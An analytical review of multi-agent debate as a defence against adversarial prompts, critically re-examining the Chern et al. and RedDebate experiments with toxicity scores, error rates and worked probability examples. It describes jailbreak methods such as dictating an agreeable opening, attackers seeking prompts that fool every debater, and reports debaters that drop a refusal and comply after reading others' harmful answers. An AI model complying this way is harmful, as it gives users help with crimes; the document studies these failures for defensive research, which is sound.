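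The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training the models against each other should make them honest. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they need. A judge that can do only fast (polynomial-time) calculations can check one model's solutions to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is thought to be far larger. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives conditions under which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power.

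The evidence in 2018 came from a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a weak classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Irving's debate is a training method, and a model trained this way can later answer users without debating. Du's debate uses models that are already trained and runs each time a user asks a question. Its debaters get no reward for winning and are supposed to revise their answers, whereas a debater that switches sides in Irving's game loses. A defence that gives ordinary models opposing roles resembles Irving's game but lacks the training, so his argument that debate encourages honesty does not apply to it.

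### The case for safety

Why would Du's kind of debate help against adversarial prompts? The argument needs three premises, and each of them could be false.

Debate can make answers safer when the models fail on different prompts. Suppose each of three models gives a harmful answer to 10% of adversarial prompts. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on only 0.1% of prompts, so at least one debater almost always objects. If they all fail on the same prompts, they fail together on 10%, and no debater objects to those answers.

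Copies of one model are likely to be close to the second case, because they share the same gaps in safety training. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) raises this problem for a panel of three GPT-5.5 models that check whether evidence supports a claim. They take the roles of sceptic, advocate and expert, but all three are the same model reading the same evidence, so their errors may be highly correlated. Using different models is more promising, although some adversarial prompts work on several of them. Randomness in sampling also helps a little.

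Debate is based on the premise that a model recognises harm in another model's answer more readily than in its own. Otherwise, one model could reread its own draft, which would take less computation. The premise is false if a model misled by the adversarial prompt is just as likely to accept another model's harmful answer. This is a real possibility because the models can normally see the prompt throughout the debate.

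Du's exam results give the premise some indirect support, since self-revision lowered accuracy by six points and debate raised it by seven. But those questions tested knowledge, and the debaters had two extra answers to draw on. A direct test would be to show a model the same harmful draft twice, once as its own work and once as another model's, and compare how often it objects.

**The safer view prevails in the exchange.** This premise requires a debater that refused to persuade one that complied, not the reverse. Du and colleagues noticed that debaters were agreeable, which could lead either one to change its answer. A harmful answer may also be longer and more detailed than a one-sentence refusal, giving other debaters more to build on if they are inclined to help. If debaters simply move towards the majority view, the premise is false whenever most of them have complied.

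### Why discussion may not help on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated two possible sources of debate's benefits: having several answers and discussing them. In their mathematical model, discussion alone adds no benefit on average.

Each debater has a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's count divided by the total, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to its belief. After each round, it adds one to the count of every answer it has read, including its own. Suppose a debater's total count is S and its belief in the correct answer is p, so the count for that answer is Sp. If it reads n answers, and each is correct with probability p, it should expect np of them to be correct. Its expected new belief is

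(Sp + np) ÷ (S + n) = p

which is the same as before. Some debates move towards the correct answer and others away from it, and the movements cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The result holds exactly if the debaters are identical and all read one another. It also depends on debaters counting answers without weighing the arguments behind them, which is the assumption that critics mainly reject.

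Voting can still help. If five debaters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 68% of the time. Discussion can remove this advantage. If all five end up copying one randomly chosen debater, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single debater. Voting also lowers accuracy when debaters are wrong more often than right. If each is independently right only 40% of the time on a two-way question, the majority is right 32% of the time.

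Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one model, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a vote without debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate and voting were nearly equal in a smaller test with GPT-4.

The accuracy of individual debaters stayed roughly level over the rounds on most question sets, as the theory predicts. But Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, so discussion can make debaters less accurate in practice.

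Choi and colleagues also cast doubt on the earlier evidence that debate beats voting. When they extracted final answers with Du's method, debate scored 75% on school mathematics and voting scored 67%. When they told the models to state their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate scored 89%. Some of debate's apparent advantage may therefore have come from the extraction program misreading answers.

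Only one of the seven question sets concerned harm. The task was to pick the more helpful or harmless of two replies, and both small models scored between 44% and 54% under every method. Guessing would score 50%, so this test shows little about whether debate helps models recognise harm.

### A worked example

Suppose two debaters receive a harmful request. The stronger favours the safe answer with probability 0.9 and the weaker with probability 0.3. Their beliefs have equal weight, with a total count of 10 each, so the stronger has 9 counts for the safe answer and the weaker has 3. Here "safe" replaces "correct" in the theory.

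Both debaters read both answers and add two counts. There are three possible results:

| Answers in the first round | Probability | Stronger debater's new belief | Weaker debater's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0.27 | 0.917 | 0.417 |
| One safe, one harmful | 0.66 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| Both harmful | 0.07 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Given these probabilities, the stronger debater's expected belief falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and the weaker debater's rises from 0.3 to 0.35. After another round, the expected beliefs are about 0.81 and 0.39. The mean stays at 0.6 throughout. With more rounds the two debaters converge, but whether a particular pair ends up nearer to the safe answer or the harmful one is random.

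The user's protection depends on which answer the system releases, so an improvement in the weaker model doesn't show that debate makes the system safer. If the stronger model would otherwise have answered alone, adding the weaker one makes the user less safe. Refusing whenever at least one of the two first answers is a refusal protects the user better than either model alone. If the answers are independent, this rule lets a harmful one through only 7% of the time without any discussion, although it also blocks more harmless requests.

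The mean stays fixed only because the two beliefs have equal weight. If the safer debater's belief has more weight, with a total count of 40 instead of 10, the mean rises to about 0.62 after one round. If the weaker debater's belief has more weight, the mean falls to about 0.58. In this model, debate therefore shifts the mean towards the safer view when the debater that holds it changes its belief less readily. Choi and colleagues extend their result to debaters that differ from each other, provided their beliefs have equal weight, but warn that the theory as a whole may not apply to such debaters.

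### When debate can beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reached a more favourable result from different assumptions. They assume that each answer reflects an underlying interpretation of the question. A debater uses the other answers as evidence about the right interpretation and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, so a well-reasoned answer can carry more weight than a single vote.

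They prove that debate beats a majority vote on the first answers under these conditions:

- the right interpretation makes a correct answer more likely than any wrong interpretation does
- the question itself fits the right interpretation best
- no debater rules out any interpretation from the start
- once the interpretation is fixed, the debaters' answers are independent
- at least one first answer clearly reflects the right interpretation.

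The last two conditions are hard to meet. Hu and colleagues accept that independence may fail when debaters copy one another or share strong biases. For a harmful request, the final condition means that at least one debater must recognise the disguised request as harmful. The theorem therefore does not cover the case where a defence is most needed, when the prompt fools every debater.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories are compatible because they describe different situations. They say discussion is neutral when similar models exchange answers on equal terms, but useful when one model has a good answer that the others can learn from. In their system, a leader model answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest low confidence.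 On 500 mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven and 74.8% for ordinary debate, and it used about a tenth as much text as ordinary debate.

The same trigger might work poorly for safety, because a model that complies with an adversarial prompt may show no sign of uncertainty, and then it would never query the other models.

#### Diversity and confidence

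Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to improve both the answers that enter a debate and the way debaters respond to them. To improve the starting answers, they drew ten from one model and kept five that were as different as possible, leaving the discussion itself unchanged. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

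They also trained the debaters to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take the others' ratings into account. If more confident answers are more often correct, and debaters give them more weight, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round, and the cancelling-out in Choi's model no longer happens.

With both changes, debate beat voting on all eight sets of results for both models, sometimes by less than a percentage point. The debaters had training that the voters lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the value of discussion. The natural correlation between diversity and benefit was also very weak, at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

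#### The October 2026 experiments

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, looked for real debates that differ from the neutral result. Under the same procedure, the older, small Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained in every round. This suggests the neutral result may describe weak debaters better than capable ones.

They divide debate's gain over voting into three parts:

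gain = correct minority answers recovered + new correct answers found − correct majority answers lost

Debate can recover a correct answer only if a model proposed it and the vote didn't select it, a situation called recoverable headroom. Debate helps overall only if the correct answers it recovers or newly produces outnumber the correct answers it changes to wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models respond to reasons or only to how many debaters give each answer. They kept the proposed answers fixed and changed what a debater read about them. In one test, they paired correct and incorrect arguments of equal length and removed the stated answers. The correct arguments moved the debater further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did in all four combinations of model and question set, which is direct evidence that debaters don't merely count answers. In another test,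 three messages supporting the correct answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This is weaker evidence, because three messages supporting a wrong answer might have been just as persuasive.

Ordinary debate also scored higher on average than a vote among 20 answers that used a similar amount of computation, with 74.8% against 71.6% for Qwen3-4B and 60.1% against 58.2% for OLMo-3-7B. But 2.5 points of Qwen3-4B's 3.2-point gain came from a single set of 60 questions on moral scenarios, and OLMo-3-7B scored three points lower with debate than with voting on one mathematics test. Zhao and colleagues conclude that debate is not generally better than voting.

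### From correct answers to safe ones

All of these theories and experiments concern questions with a correct answer. Applying them to harmful requests is an inference, and some of the proposed improvements might make answers to those requests less safe. Choosing more diverse first answers helps when the correct answer is hard to find, but if most of the first answers are refusals, it could bring in the one that complies. Using the debaters' confidence helps only if the more confident debater is usually the safer one, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes a model sure that helping is right.

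A vote is also harder to define for written replies than for multiple-choice answers. Two replies to a dangerous request may both refuse and still reveal different amounts of useful detail, so someone has to decide which replies count as the same and which text the user will see.

Benchmarks and attacks differ most in how the questions are chosen. A benchmark uses a fixed sample of questions, and a debater with an average accuracy of 60% will answer many of them correctly. An attacker looks for prompts on which most debaters comply, and a majority vote makes a harmful answer to those prompts more likely.

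## What did the first test of debate on red-team prompts find?

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), at Carnegie Mellon University, ran Du's procedure on red-team prompts in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*. They tested whether a model would make its answer safer after reading another model's, or whether a model that gave toxic answers would make its partner's answers more toxic. They found some of both. A model that they had steered towards harmful answers became much less toxic when it debated a safe one, but the safe model working alone was less toxic than either model after the debate.

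### Models and instructions

Every debate had two debaters, who revised their first answers over two rounds.

Three of the models came from the Llama 2 family, all with 7 billion parameters:

- the base model, which only predicts text and has no safety training
- the chat model, which Meta had trained with human feedback to refuse harmful requests
- an "uncensored" chat model, which an outside developer had retrained on unfiltered conversations, removing much of its tendency to refuse.

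The other three came from OpenAI. Text-davinci-003 and the weaker text-curie-001 followed instructions but had relatively little safety training, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had more.

Chern and colleagues also varied the debaters' instructions. Harmless debaters received explicit safety instructions, and neutral ones received only the request. To make the uncensored Llama harmful, the researchers dictated an agreeable opening for its answer, a technique that Wei and colleagues had tested. These harmful debaters represented models that an attacker had jailbroken or "poisoned".

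For comparison, some models revised their own answers twice without a partner. The sample prompt for self-revision asked the model to verify that its answer was correct and then repeat it. The prompt didn't mention harm, so a model could follow it by confirming that its dangerous instructions were accurate and repeating them. The debate prompt didn't mention harm either, but a debater with a safe partner could usually read that partner's refusal. Debate also used more computation, since two debaters wrote six answers and a self-revising model wrote three.

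### The 100 prompts

Chern and colleagues took their prompts from the opening messages of crowdworkers' conversations in the Ganguli data. They ranked the conversations by harmlessness score, kept the "5% highest-scoring" (about 1,950) and used the top 100.

It is unclear which end of the ranking Chern and colleagues used. Ganguli and colleagues explain that in the original data, a lower score means a more harmful reply. Read literally, Chern and colleagues' description means they chose the conversations in which the assistant behaved best, which would mostly be failed attacks. But their conclusion describes the prompts as previously successful, so they may have reversed the scale.

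The opening of a successful conversation may itself be ineffective, because the worker could have obtained the harmful reply several turns later. The four published examples ask openly about a cruel prank, taking revenge undetected, making crack cocaine and fitting card readers to cash machines. Apart from the dictated openings and other harmful instructions that the researchers added, the experiment therefore tested how models respond to plainly worded requests more than how they resist jailbreaks.

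### Two toxicity scores

Chern and colleagues scored every answer with Perspective API and with their own classifier. They built the classifier by training the Llama chat model on about 70,000 messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The classifier labels a message as offensive or inoffensive, and its score is the probability it assigns to "offensive".

Chern and colleagues compared the scorers on labelled messages using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Their classifier reached 0.746, slightly below the 0.783 of an older classifier made for the same dataset. Perspective API reached 0.475. They set the threshold so that about 40% of messages in a validation set exceeded it. If about 40% of the messages really were offensive, labelling them at random would give an F1 of 0.40, so Perspective API did little better than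 chance.

Later research gives more reasons to distrust Perspective's scores here. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could miss harmful details further down. They also dispute the common reading of a score as the share of people who would call the text toxic. According to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), scores below 0.3 generally count as benign, and longer texts tend to score lower. Every Perspective average in Chern's main results lies between 0.029 and 0.180, so by that convention even the debaters steered towards harm produced benign text on average.

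The researchers' own classifier is the better measure, but it also scores offensive language rather than whether an answer helps someone do harm. The scale also has no clear zero point, since the Llama chat model's answers averaged about 0.27 even though it refused most requests. So a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62% of answers were harmful, and none of these results can be converted into an attack success rate.

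### Debates between Llama models

The table, based on one by Chern and colleagues, gives the average classifier score at each stage. Lower scores mean less toxic answers.

| Set-up | Model and instruction | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Chat, harmless | 0.273 | – | – |
| Alone | Uncensored, harmless | 0.352 | – | – |
| Self-revision | Base, default | 0.552 | 0.433 | 0.405 |
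| Self-revision | Uncensored, harmful | 0.621 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| Pair A | Chat, harmless | 0.270 | 0.345 | 0.356 |
| Pair A | Base, default | 0.570 | 0.462 | 0.427 |
| Pair B | Chat, harmless | 0.279 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Pair B | Uncensored, harmful | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.426 |
| Pair C | Uncensored, harmless | 0.352 | 0.428 | 0.406 |
| Pair C | Uncensored, harmful | 0.621 | 0.486 | 0.435 |
| Pair D | Uncensored, harmful | 0.619 | 0.532 | 0.519 |
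| Pair D | Uncensored, harmful | 0.619 | 0.554 | 0.532 |

Debate had its best result in pair B. Debating with the safe chat model lowered the harmful uncensored model's score from 0.620 to 0.426, while self-revision lowered it only to 0.527. The same uncensored model scored 0.352 when given harmless instructions. Relative to that baseline, debate removed about 72% of the harmful instruction's effect and self-revision about 35%.

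The gap between 0.426 and 0.527 could be partly due to chance. An average of 100 scores between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.05, so the difference between two independent averages of this kind has a standard error of at most 0.07. The true error is probably smaller because the models answered the same prompts, but Chern and colleagues gave no measure of spread in their tables.

Debate helped the base model no more than self-revision did, lowering its score by 0.143 compared with 0.147. A later study of reasoning tasks, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), similarly found that self-revision matched or beat debate among copies of one model on difficult exam questions.

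Both debaters in pair D were harmful, and they ended with scores of 0.519 and 0.532, practically the same as with self-revision. Their first answers had identical average scores under each scorer, so they may have started from the same text. In that case, reading a partner's answer would have been much like rereading their own.

Harmful models improved even without a safe partner. Chern and colleagues describe a harmful debater as one with a "harmful initial response prompt", which suggests that they dictated only the opening of the first answer. If so, the later fall in harmfulness came partly from the attack ending, whereas a real attacker's instruction would remain in the conversation.

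Pair D is also closer than pair B to an ordinary attack on a debate system, in which the adversarial prompt reaches every debater. In pair B, the researchers misled one debater and gave the other explicit safety instructions, which guaranteed the disagreement that debate needs. The result for pair B is more relevant to a system in which an attacker has corrupted one model but cannot reach the others.

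### The safe model alone

The harmless chat model scored 0.273 by itself. After debating the harmful model, it scored 0.358 and its partner scored 0.426. The chat model alone therefore gave less toxic answers, on average, than either debater, and it generated one answer instead of six. Chern and colleagues do not stress this comparison, but it matters most to a developer who already has a safe model.

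Something other than the harmful partner may have made the chat model worse, since its score rose by almost the same amount when it was paired with the base model (0.086) as with the harmful one (0.079). Revising an answer could have raised its score even without a partner, but Chern and colleagues did not report results for the chat model revising its own answers alone. The classifier might also rate a refusal as more offensive if it repeats or criticises a partner's dangerous suggestion than if it is short. Perspective API scores barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.081.

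A developer may not know which of the two models is compromised. If the system picks one of their answers at random, the expected toxicity is the average for the pair, which we can compare with and without debate. The figures without debate use self-revised answers for harmful and base models, but first answers for harmless models because no self-revision scores are available for them.

| Pair | Expected score without debate | Expected score after debate |
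|---|---|---|
| Safe chat and base | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Safe chat and harmful uncensored | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Harmless and harmful uncensored | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two harmful uncensored | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Debate barely changed the expected toxicity score in three pairs and raised it in the fourth. In the three mixed pairs, it mainly brought the debaters' scores closer together, as the safer model's score rose and the more toxic model's fell. This only loosely resembles Choi's neutral model, in which individual beliefs move but their average does not, because a toxicity score is not a belief and the average score also falls when harmful models revise alone.

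### Debates between OpenAI models

The debates between OpenAI models had less consistent results.

| Set-up | Model and instruction | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful | 0.184 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Self-revision | Davinci, harmless | 0.405 | 0.436 | 0.231 |
| Self-revision | Curie, harmless | 0.438 | 0.607 | 0.601 |
| Pair E | Davinci, harmless | 0.213 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
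| Pair E | Davinci, harmless | 0.220 | 0.257 | 0.254 |
| Pair F | Curie, harmful | 0.782 | 0.783 | 0.577 |
| Pair F | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmless | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.171 |
| Pair G | Davinci, neutral | 0.198 | 0.583 | 0.671 |
| Pair G | Davinci, harmful | 0.672 | 0.807 | 0.826 |

In pair G, the neutral Davinci's toxicity score rose from 0.198 to 0.671, about where its harmful partner had started. The partner's score also rose, to 0.826. The neutral model's increase is far too large to be chance, and Perspective API also gave both models higher scores after the debate. Chern and colleagues contrast this pair with the two harmful Llamas, whose scores both fell. They suggest that the uncensored Llama may have kept some of its safety training, or that its conversation format gave better control over the answers.

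The best result among these models came when Curie debated with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Curie's toxicity score fell from 0.782 to 0.577, entirely in the second round. GPT-3.5 Turbo also improved slightly, to 0.171, so a safer partner doesn't always get worse. However, when the researchers had told it to be harmful, it scored 0.184 alone and 0.168 after revising its own answers, so debate did no better than self-revision. Curie's final answers were also still far more toxic than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Curie is a poor test of debate because, when it revised alone, it could not follow the instructions well enough to produce meaningful text.

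The OpenAI results are harder to trust because the first answers are inconsistent. A harmless Davinci had a toxicity score of 0.405 on its first answer when it was alone, but 0.213 and 0.220 in pair E, before either debater had read anything from the other. The model and the type of instruction were nominally the same, so something else must have differed, such as the exact prompt or the sampling. The two debaters' scores hardly changed during the debate, and they finished on either side of the 0.231 that Davinci reached by self-revision. Comparing their final answers with the first solitary answer would therefore make it seem, wrongly, that debate had halved the toxicity.

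Chern and colleagues also include an example of a debate between two Davinci models. When asked for help committing a crime, one model listed types of crime and supposed reading material. After reading the other model's refusal, it dropped the list and warned about prison and fines, but still said it could help. The new answer contains less usable help but isn't a refusal, and a toxicity score records little of this difference.

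### Four topics and two weak spots

Chern and colleagues also examined which topics drew the most toxic answers. A program converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and k-means clustering put prompts with similar numbers together. They tried between one and ten groups and chose four, the point after which further groups made the clusters only slightly tighter. They then read the prompts and named the groups:

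- insults and emotional harm
- privacy violation
- unlawful activities and intrusions
- physical violence and harm.

Davinci's answers were most toxic on insults and emotional harm, with an average Perspective score of about 0.164, and least toxic on privacy violation, at 0.057. The base Llama's answers were most toxic on privacy violation, at 0.354, and scored only about 0.08 on violence and on unlawful activities.

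The different weak spots suggest that models from different families might correct each other's failures better than two copies of one model would, but the evidence is weak. If the prompts were evenly divided, each group would have only 25, and the privacy group could be smaller. If it had ten prompts, three or four very hostile answers would be enough to produce the Llama average.

Perspective API is also especially unsuitable for this comparison, because prompts about insults invite hostile language and prompts about privacy mostly don't. Davinci's low privacy score may therefore reflect a lack of hostile language more than successful refusals. *Retention Score* (2024), a study of jailbreak risks in models that read images as well as text, calls the service suboptimal for assessing harmful instructions and uses a language model to judge the answers instead. Chern and colleagues used Perspective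 API because it was faster than their own classifier, and they acknowledged that a more accurate classifier could help. They left open whether debate works better on some topics than on others.

### Which claims hold up

The paper's main claim is that debate can reduce toxicity when a jailbroken or weaker model debates a safer or more capable one. This is well supported for the uncensored Llama, but only for that model's own answers. It doesn't follow that the pair is safer than the safer model alone.

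Chern and colleagues also report that debate beat self-revision for every harmful debater. Their tables allow this comparison for only one such model, the uncensored Llama. It did better with debate than with self-revision in three of four results and slightly worse in the fourth (0.532 against 0.527). By Perspective API's scores, it did better with debate in all four. The harmful versions of Curie and Davinci have no self-revision results, and the harmful Davinci became more toxic during its debate.

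The claim that debate generally helps a little, even for models with safety training, has little support. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 0.028, but the Llama chat model got worse in both of its debates. The two harmless Davincis' final scores were slightly higher on average with the classifier and slightly lower with Perspective API.

Their last main claim is that a harmless partner influences a model more than a harmful one does. To test this, they gave the uncensored Llama a partner whose answer never changed and let it revise for five rounds. The harmful version moved more towards a harmless partner than the harmless version moved towards a harmful one, mostly in the first two rounds. Keeping the partner's answer fixed isolates the direction of influence, but the harmful version also becomes less toxic when it revises alone, so the partner didn't cause all of its movement. In pair C, the harmful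 debater's toxicity fell by 0.186 and the harmless one's rose by 0.054. Subtracting the 0.094 fall that self-revision produced leaves a fall of 0.092, which is still larger than the harmless debater's rise but much closer to it. Among the Davinci models, the harmful partner had the stronger influence. Chern and colleagues caution that the effect depends on the model and its instructions.

The researchers didn't report how debate changed answers to harmless requests, so its false alarm rate and any loss of usefulness are unknown. Later researchers moved away from average toxicity scores. For example, *RedDebate* (2025) reports that debate reduced unsafe outputs on safety benchmarks, and that adding a memory of earlier debates reduced them further.

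### What researchers can still repeat

Nobody can rerun the OpenAI half of the experiment. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down Davinci and Curie on 4 January 2024, a week before Chern and colleagues submitted their paper, and this version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that September. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues found that the API's developer retrained the scoring model without giving researchers fixed versions to cite, so an exact repeat would have been difficult even before then.

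The prompts are still available but may now be too easy. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, describes a fixed test of 995 items from the same conversations. It lists the test as saturated, meaning that the test no longer separates strong models well. A new experiment with current models would need harder prompts, preferably ones an attacker had adapted to the debate.

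Researchers can still repeat the Llama half of the test, since the models have public weights and Chern and colleagues released their code. The most informative addition would be a run in which the safe chat model revises its own answers without a partner. If its score rose to about 0.36 again, the harmful partner would not be the cause of the rise.

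## Do later debate designs work better, and is the gain more than extra computation?

Later debate designs add a questioner, opposing roles or a memory of past failures. *RedDebate*, by Ali Asad and three colleagues at Queen's University in Canada, reports the largest set of experiments on these designs. Its results are counts of harmful answers, which are easier to interpret than the average toxicity scores used by Chern and colleagues. Some of the new designs worked much better than ordinary debate, but most of the improvement came from stored lessons and a filter, which a single model could also use. On direct requests, a single model with written safety rules did better than any debate without memory.

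### Three debate formats

Asad and colleagues tested two groups of three models with public weights. The first group was Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini. The second was Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and R1-8B, a small Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes because long reasoning would have used up most of the 512 tokens allowed for each answer.

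Each debate lasted three rounds and took one of three forms:

- **Peer debate:** all three models follow the basic procedure from Du and colleagues.
- **Devil and angel:** one model answers, another attacks the answer whether or not it is safe, and the third supports it. The models take turns in each role.
- **Socratic debate:** the three models debate as peers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini questions them between rounds. It asks for evidence and challenges assumptions but does not propose an answer.

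The tests used fixed prompts from two benchmarks. HarmBench has 400 direct requests for harmful help, and CoSafe has indirect ones that depend on an earlier conversation. Debaters failed most often on HarmBench's copyright and chemical synthesis requests, so not every failure was dangerous.

The judge was Llama Guard, a guard model, trained specifically to label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. Its labels matched human labels on 87% of 315 debate answers, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 94%. These figures imply that about 79% of the answers belonged to the class the judge was measured on detecting. Few debates produced such a high share of harmful answers, so that class was probably "safe". If so, Llama Guard missed nearly two in five harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 6% of safe ones. Because these errors partly cancel out, it would have labelled about 18% of the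 answers harmful, compared with 21% for the human labels.

### Results without memory

The error rate is the share of harmful answers across all debaters and all three rounds. It includes the first round, when no debater has seen another's answer, so it understates how much the answers improve by the end.

| Method | HarmBench, first group | HarmBench, second group | CoSafe, first group | CoSafe, second group |
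|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Peer debate | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Devil and angel | 24.9% | 36.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Socratic debate | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |

Peer debate did only slightly better than self-revision. In the first group, most of its advantage on HarmBench came from Mistral, the least safe model, which had an error rate of 37.2% in peer debate and 48.5% when revising alone. Llama, the safest, did a little worse with peers (21.3%) than alone (19.1%). Chern and colleagues had found a similar pattern.

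Socratic debate was the best of the three formats on both benchmarks, but its average for the first group was no better than Llama revising its own answers, and its average for the second group (28.9%) was about the same as Gemma revising alone (29.1%). A developer could do better by running the debate and releasing only the safest model's answer. In Socratic debate, Llama's own error rate fell to 15.8% and Gemma's to 24.8%, about four points lower than with self-revision, but the developer has to run two more debaters and a questioner.

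The case for using the safest model alone is much stronger when the models differ more. In another group, the researchers combined R1-8B and Grok-3-mini with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. GPT-OSS alone gave harmful answers to 1.3% of HarmBench prompts, while the group's average was at least 20.7% in every debate format. GPT-OSS nearly always gave a brief refusal and took no further part, so it did little to correct the other two.

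### Safe answers that became harmful

Llama and Phi often began with a short, safe reply and gave a harmful one later. In one published debate, a model refused in the first round while the other two complied, but it also complied after reading their answers.

Asad and colleagues treat these reversals as useful discoveries because they reveal weaknesses that a single question would miss. That is true for a red team, but when debate is used as a user-facing defence, the reversals are harmful answers that the debate caused.

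The devil-and-angel format caused the most reversals. Socratic debate caused fewer, but they happened sooner. A version of Llama without instruction training also performed poorly in debate. It ignored the other models' arguments, and its error rate rose from 33.8% in the first round to 43.3% in the second, then fell to 38.8%.

Ending the debate as soon as every answer in a round is safe avoids some reversals. In a full HarmBench run, this removed 1,686 of the 3,600 answers. The researchers see a drawback, because their system learns from the failures that later rounds would have produced. When they rebuilt one of its memories without those lessons, the error rate rose from 16.0% to 17.8%. For a system already in use, stopping early looks better than continuing, since it uses less computation and gives the debaters no further chance to abandon a refusal.

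### Self-critique with written rules

In self-critique, a model answers, checks its answer against human-written rules, and rewrites it. The researchers followed Anthropic's Constitutional AI method and drew the rules at random for each revision. The model works alone, as in self-revision, but has explicit guidance on what to look for.

Compared with unguided self-revision on HarmBench, that guidance lowered the error rate by 17.5 points in the first group and 28.7 in the second. Debating with peers lowered it by 4.1 and 2.3 points, and Socratic debate by 11.9 and 8.1. The models could evidently recognise much of the harm in their own answers once instructed to look for it. Unguided self-revision is therefore a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't show that a model needs other models to find its mistakes.

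On CoSafe the order was reversed, and self-critique had a higher error rate than Socratic debate and even than a single answer. One possible reason is that over 90% of the first answers were already safe, so revision had many more chances to make a safe answer harmful than to correct a harmful one. If revision made 2% of the safe answers harmful, it would have to correct almost a quarter of the harmful ones to keep the error rate from rising.

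*RedDebate* presents debate as better than self-critique, but on HarmBench this holds only after the debaters receive a memory.

### Four kinds of stored lessons

Whenever Llama Guard flags an answer, GPT-4o-mini reads the debate and writes a short explanation of what went wrong. The system can store these lessons in four ways:

- **Text memory** keeps them in a database and adds the five most relevant to the debaters' instructions for each new prompt.
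- **Trained memory** fine-tunes a small set of extra parameters in each debater, and repeats the training after every ten new lessons.
- **Combined memory** uses both methods.
- **Guardrail memory** turns the lessons into rules that describe kinds of harmful request. A separate program refuses any prompt that matches a rule before the debaters can answer it.

The researchers added each kind to Socratic debate and measured the error rate on HarmBench again.

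| Memory | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Text | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Combined | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Guardrail | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The lowest error rates, 3.6% and 0.2%, thus come from a filter that blocks prompts resembling past failures. In the second group, the filter matched 61% to 74% of the prompts, depending on the model. The models do not debate the prompts it blocks.

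These two figures probably also overstate how well the filter works. The researchers built the first group's rules from 120 randomly chosen HarmBench debates and do not report excluding those prompts from the test. They chose 120 because it gave better results than 80 or 200. The filter software often crashed or returned badly formatted text, and they left those responses out of the error rates. This excluded 25% of Phi's responses and 13% to 22% of those from each model in the second group.

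Every test used the filter inside a debate system, so its effect on a single model answering once is unknown. But the debate format hardly mattered once the filter was in place. The first group's error rate was then 3.1% in peer debate and 3.6% in Socratic debate.

#### How much is due to debate?

The text-memory results better separate the effect of the lessons from that of debate, because the researchers also scored single-round debates, in which the models don't read one another's answers. For the first group, the lessons alone cut the error rate from 36.8% to 16.5%. Three rounds of peer debate without lessons cut it to 28.9%, and debate with lessons cut it to 11.7%.

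The three-round figures include the first round. If first-round error was the same as in the one-round tests, error in the later rounds averaged about 25% without lessons and 9% with them. By this estimate, lessons alone reduced error by about 20 percentage points and debate alone by about 12. Adding debate to lessons reduced error by about 7 points more than lessons alone. Longer debates did not help further, as the error rate with lessons and five rounds was 18.4%, higher than with one round.

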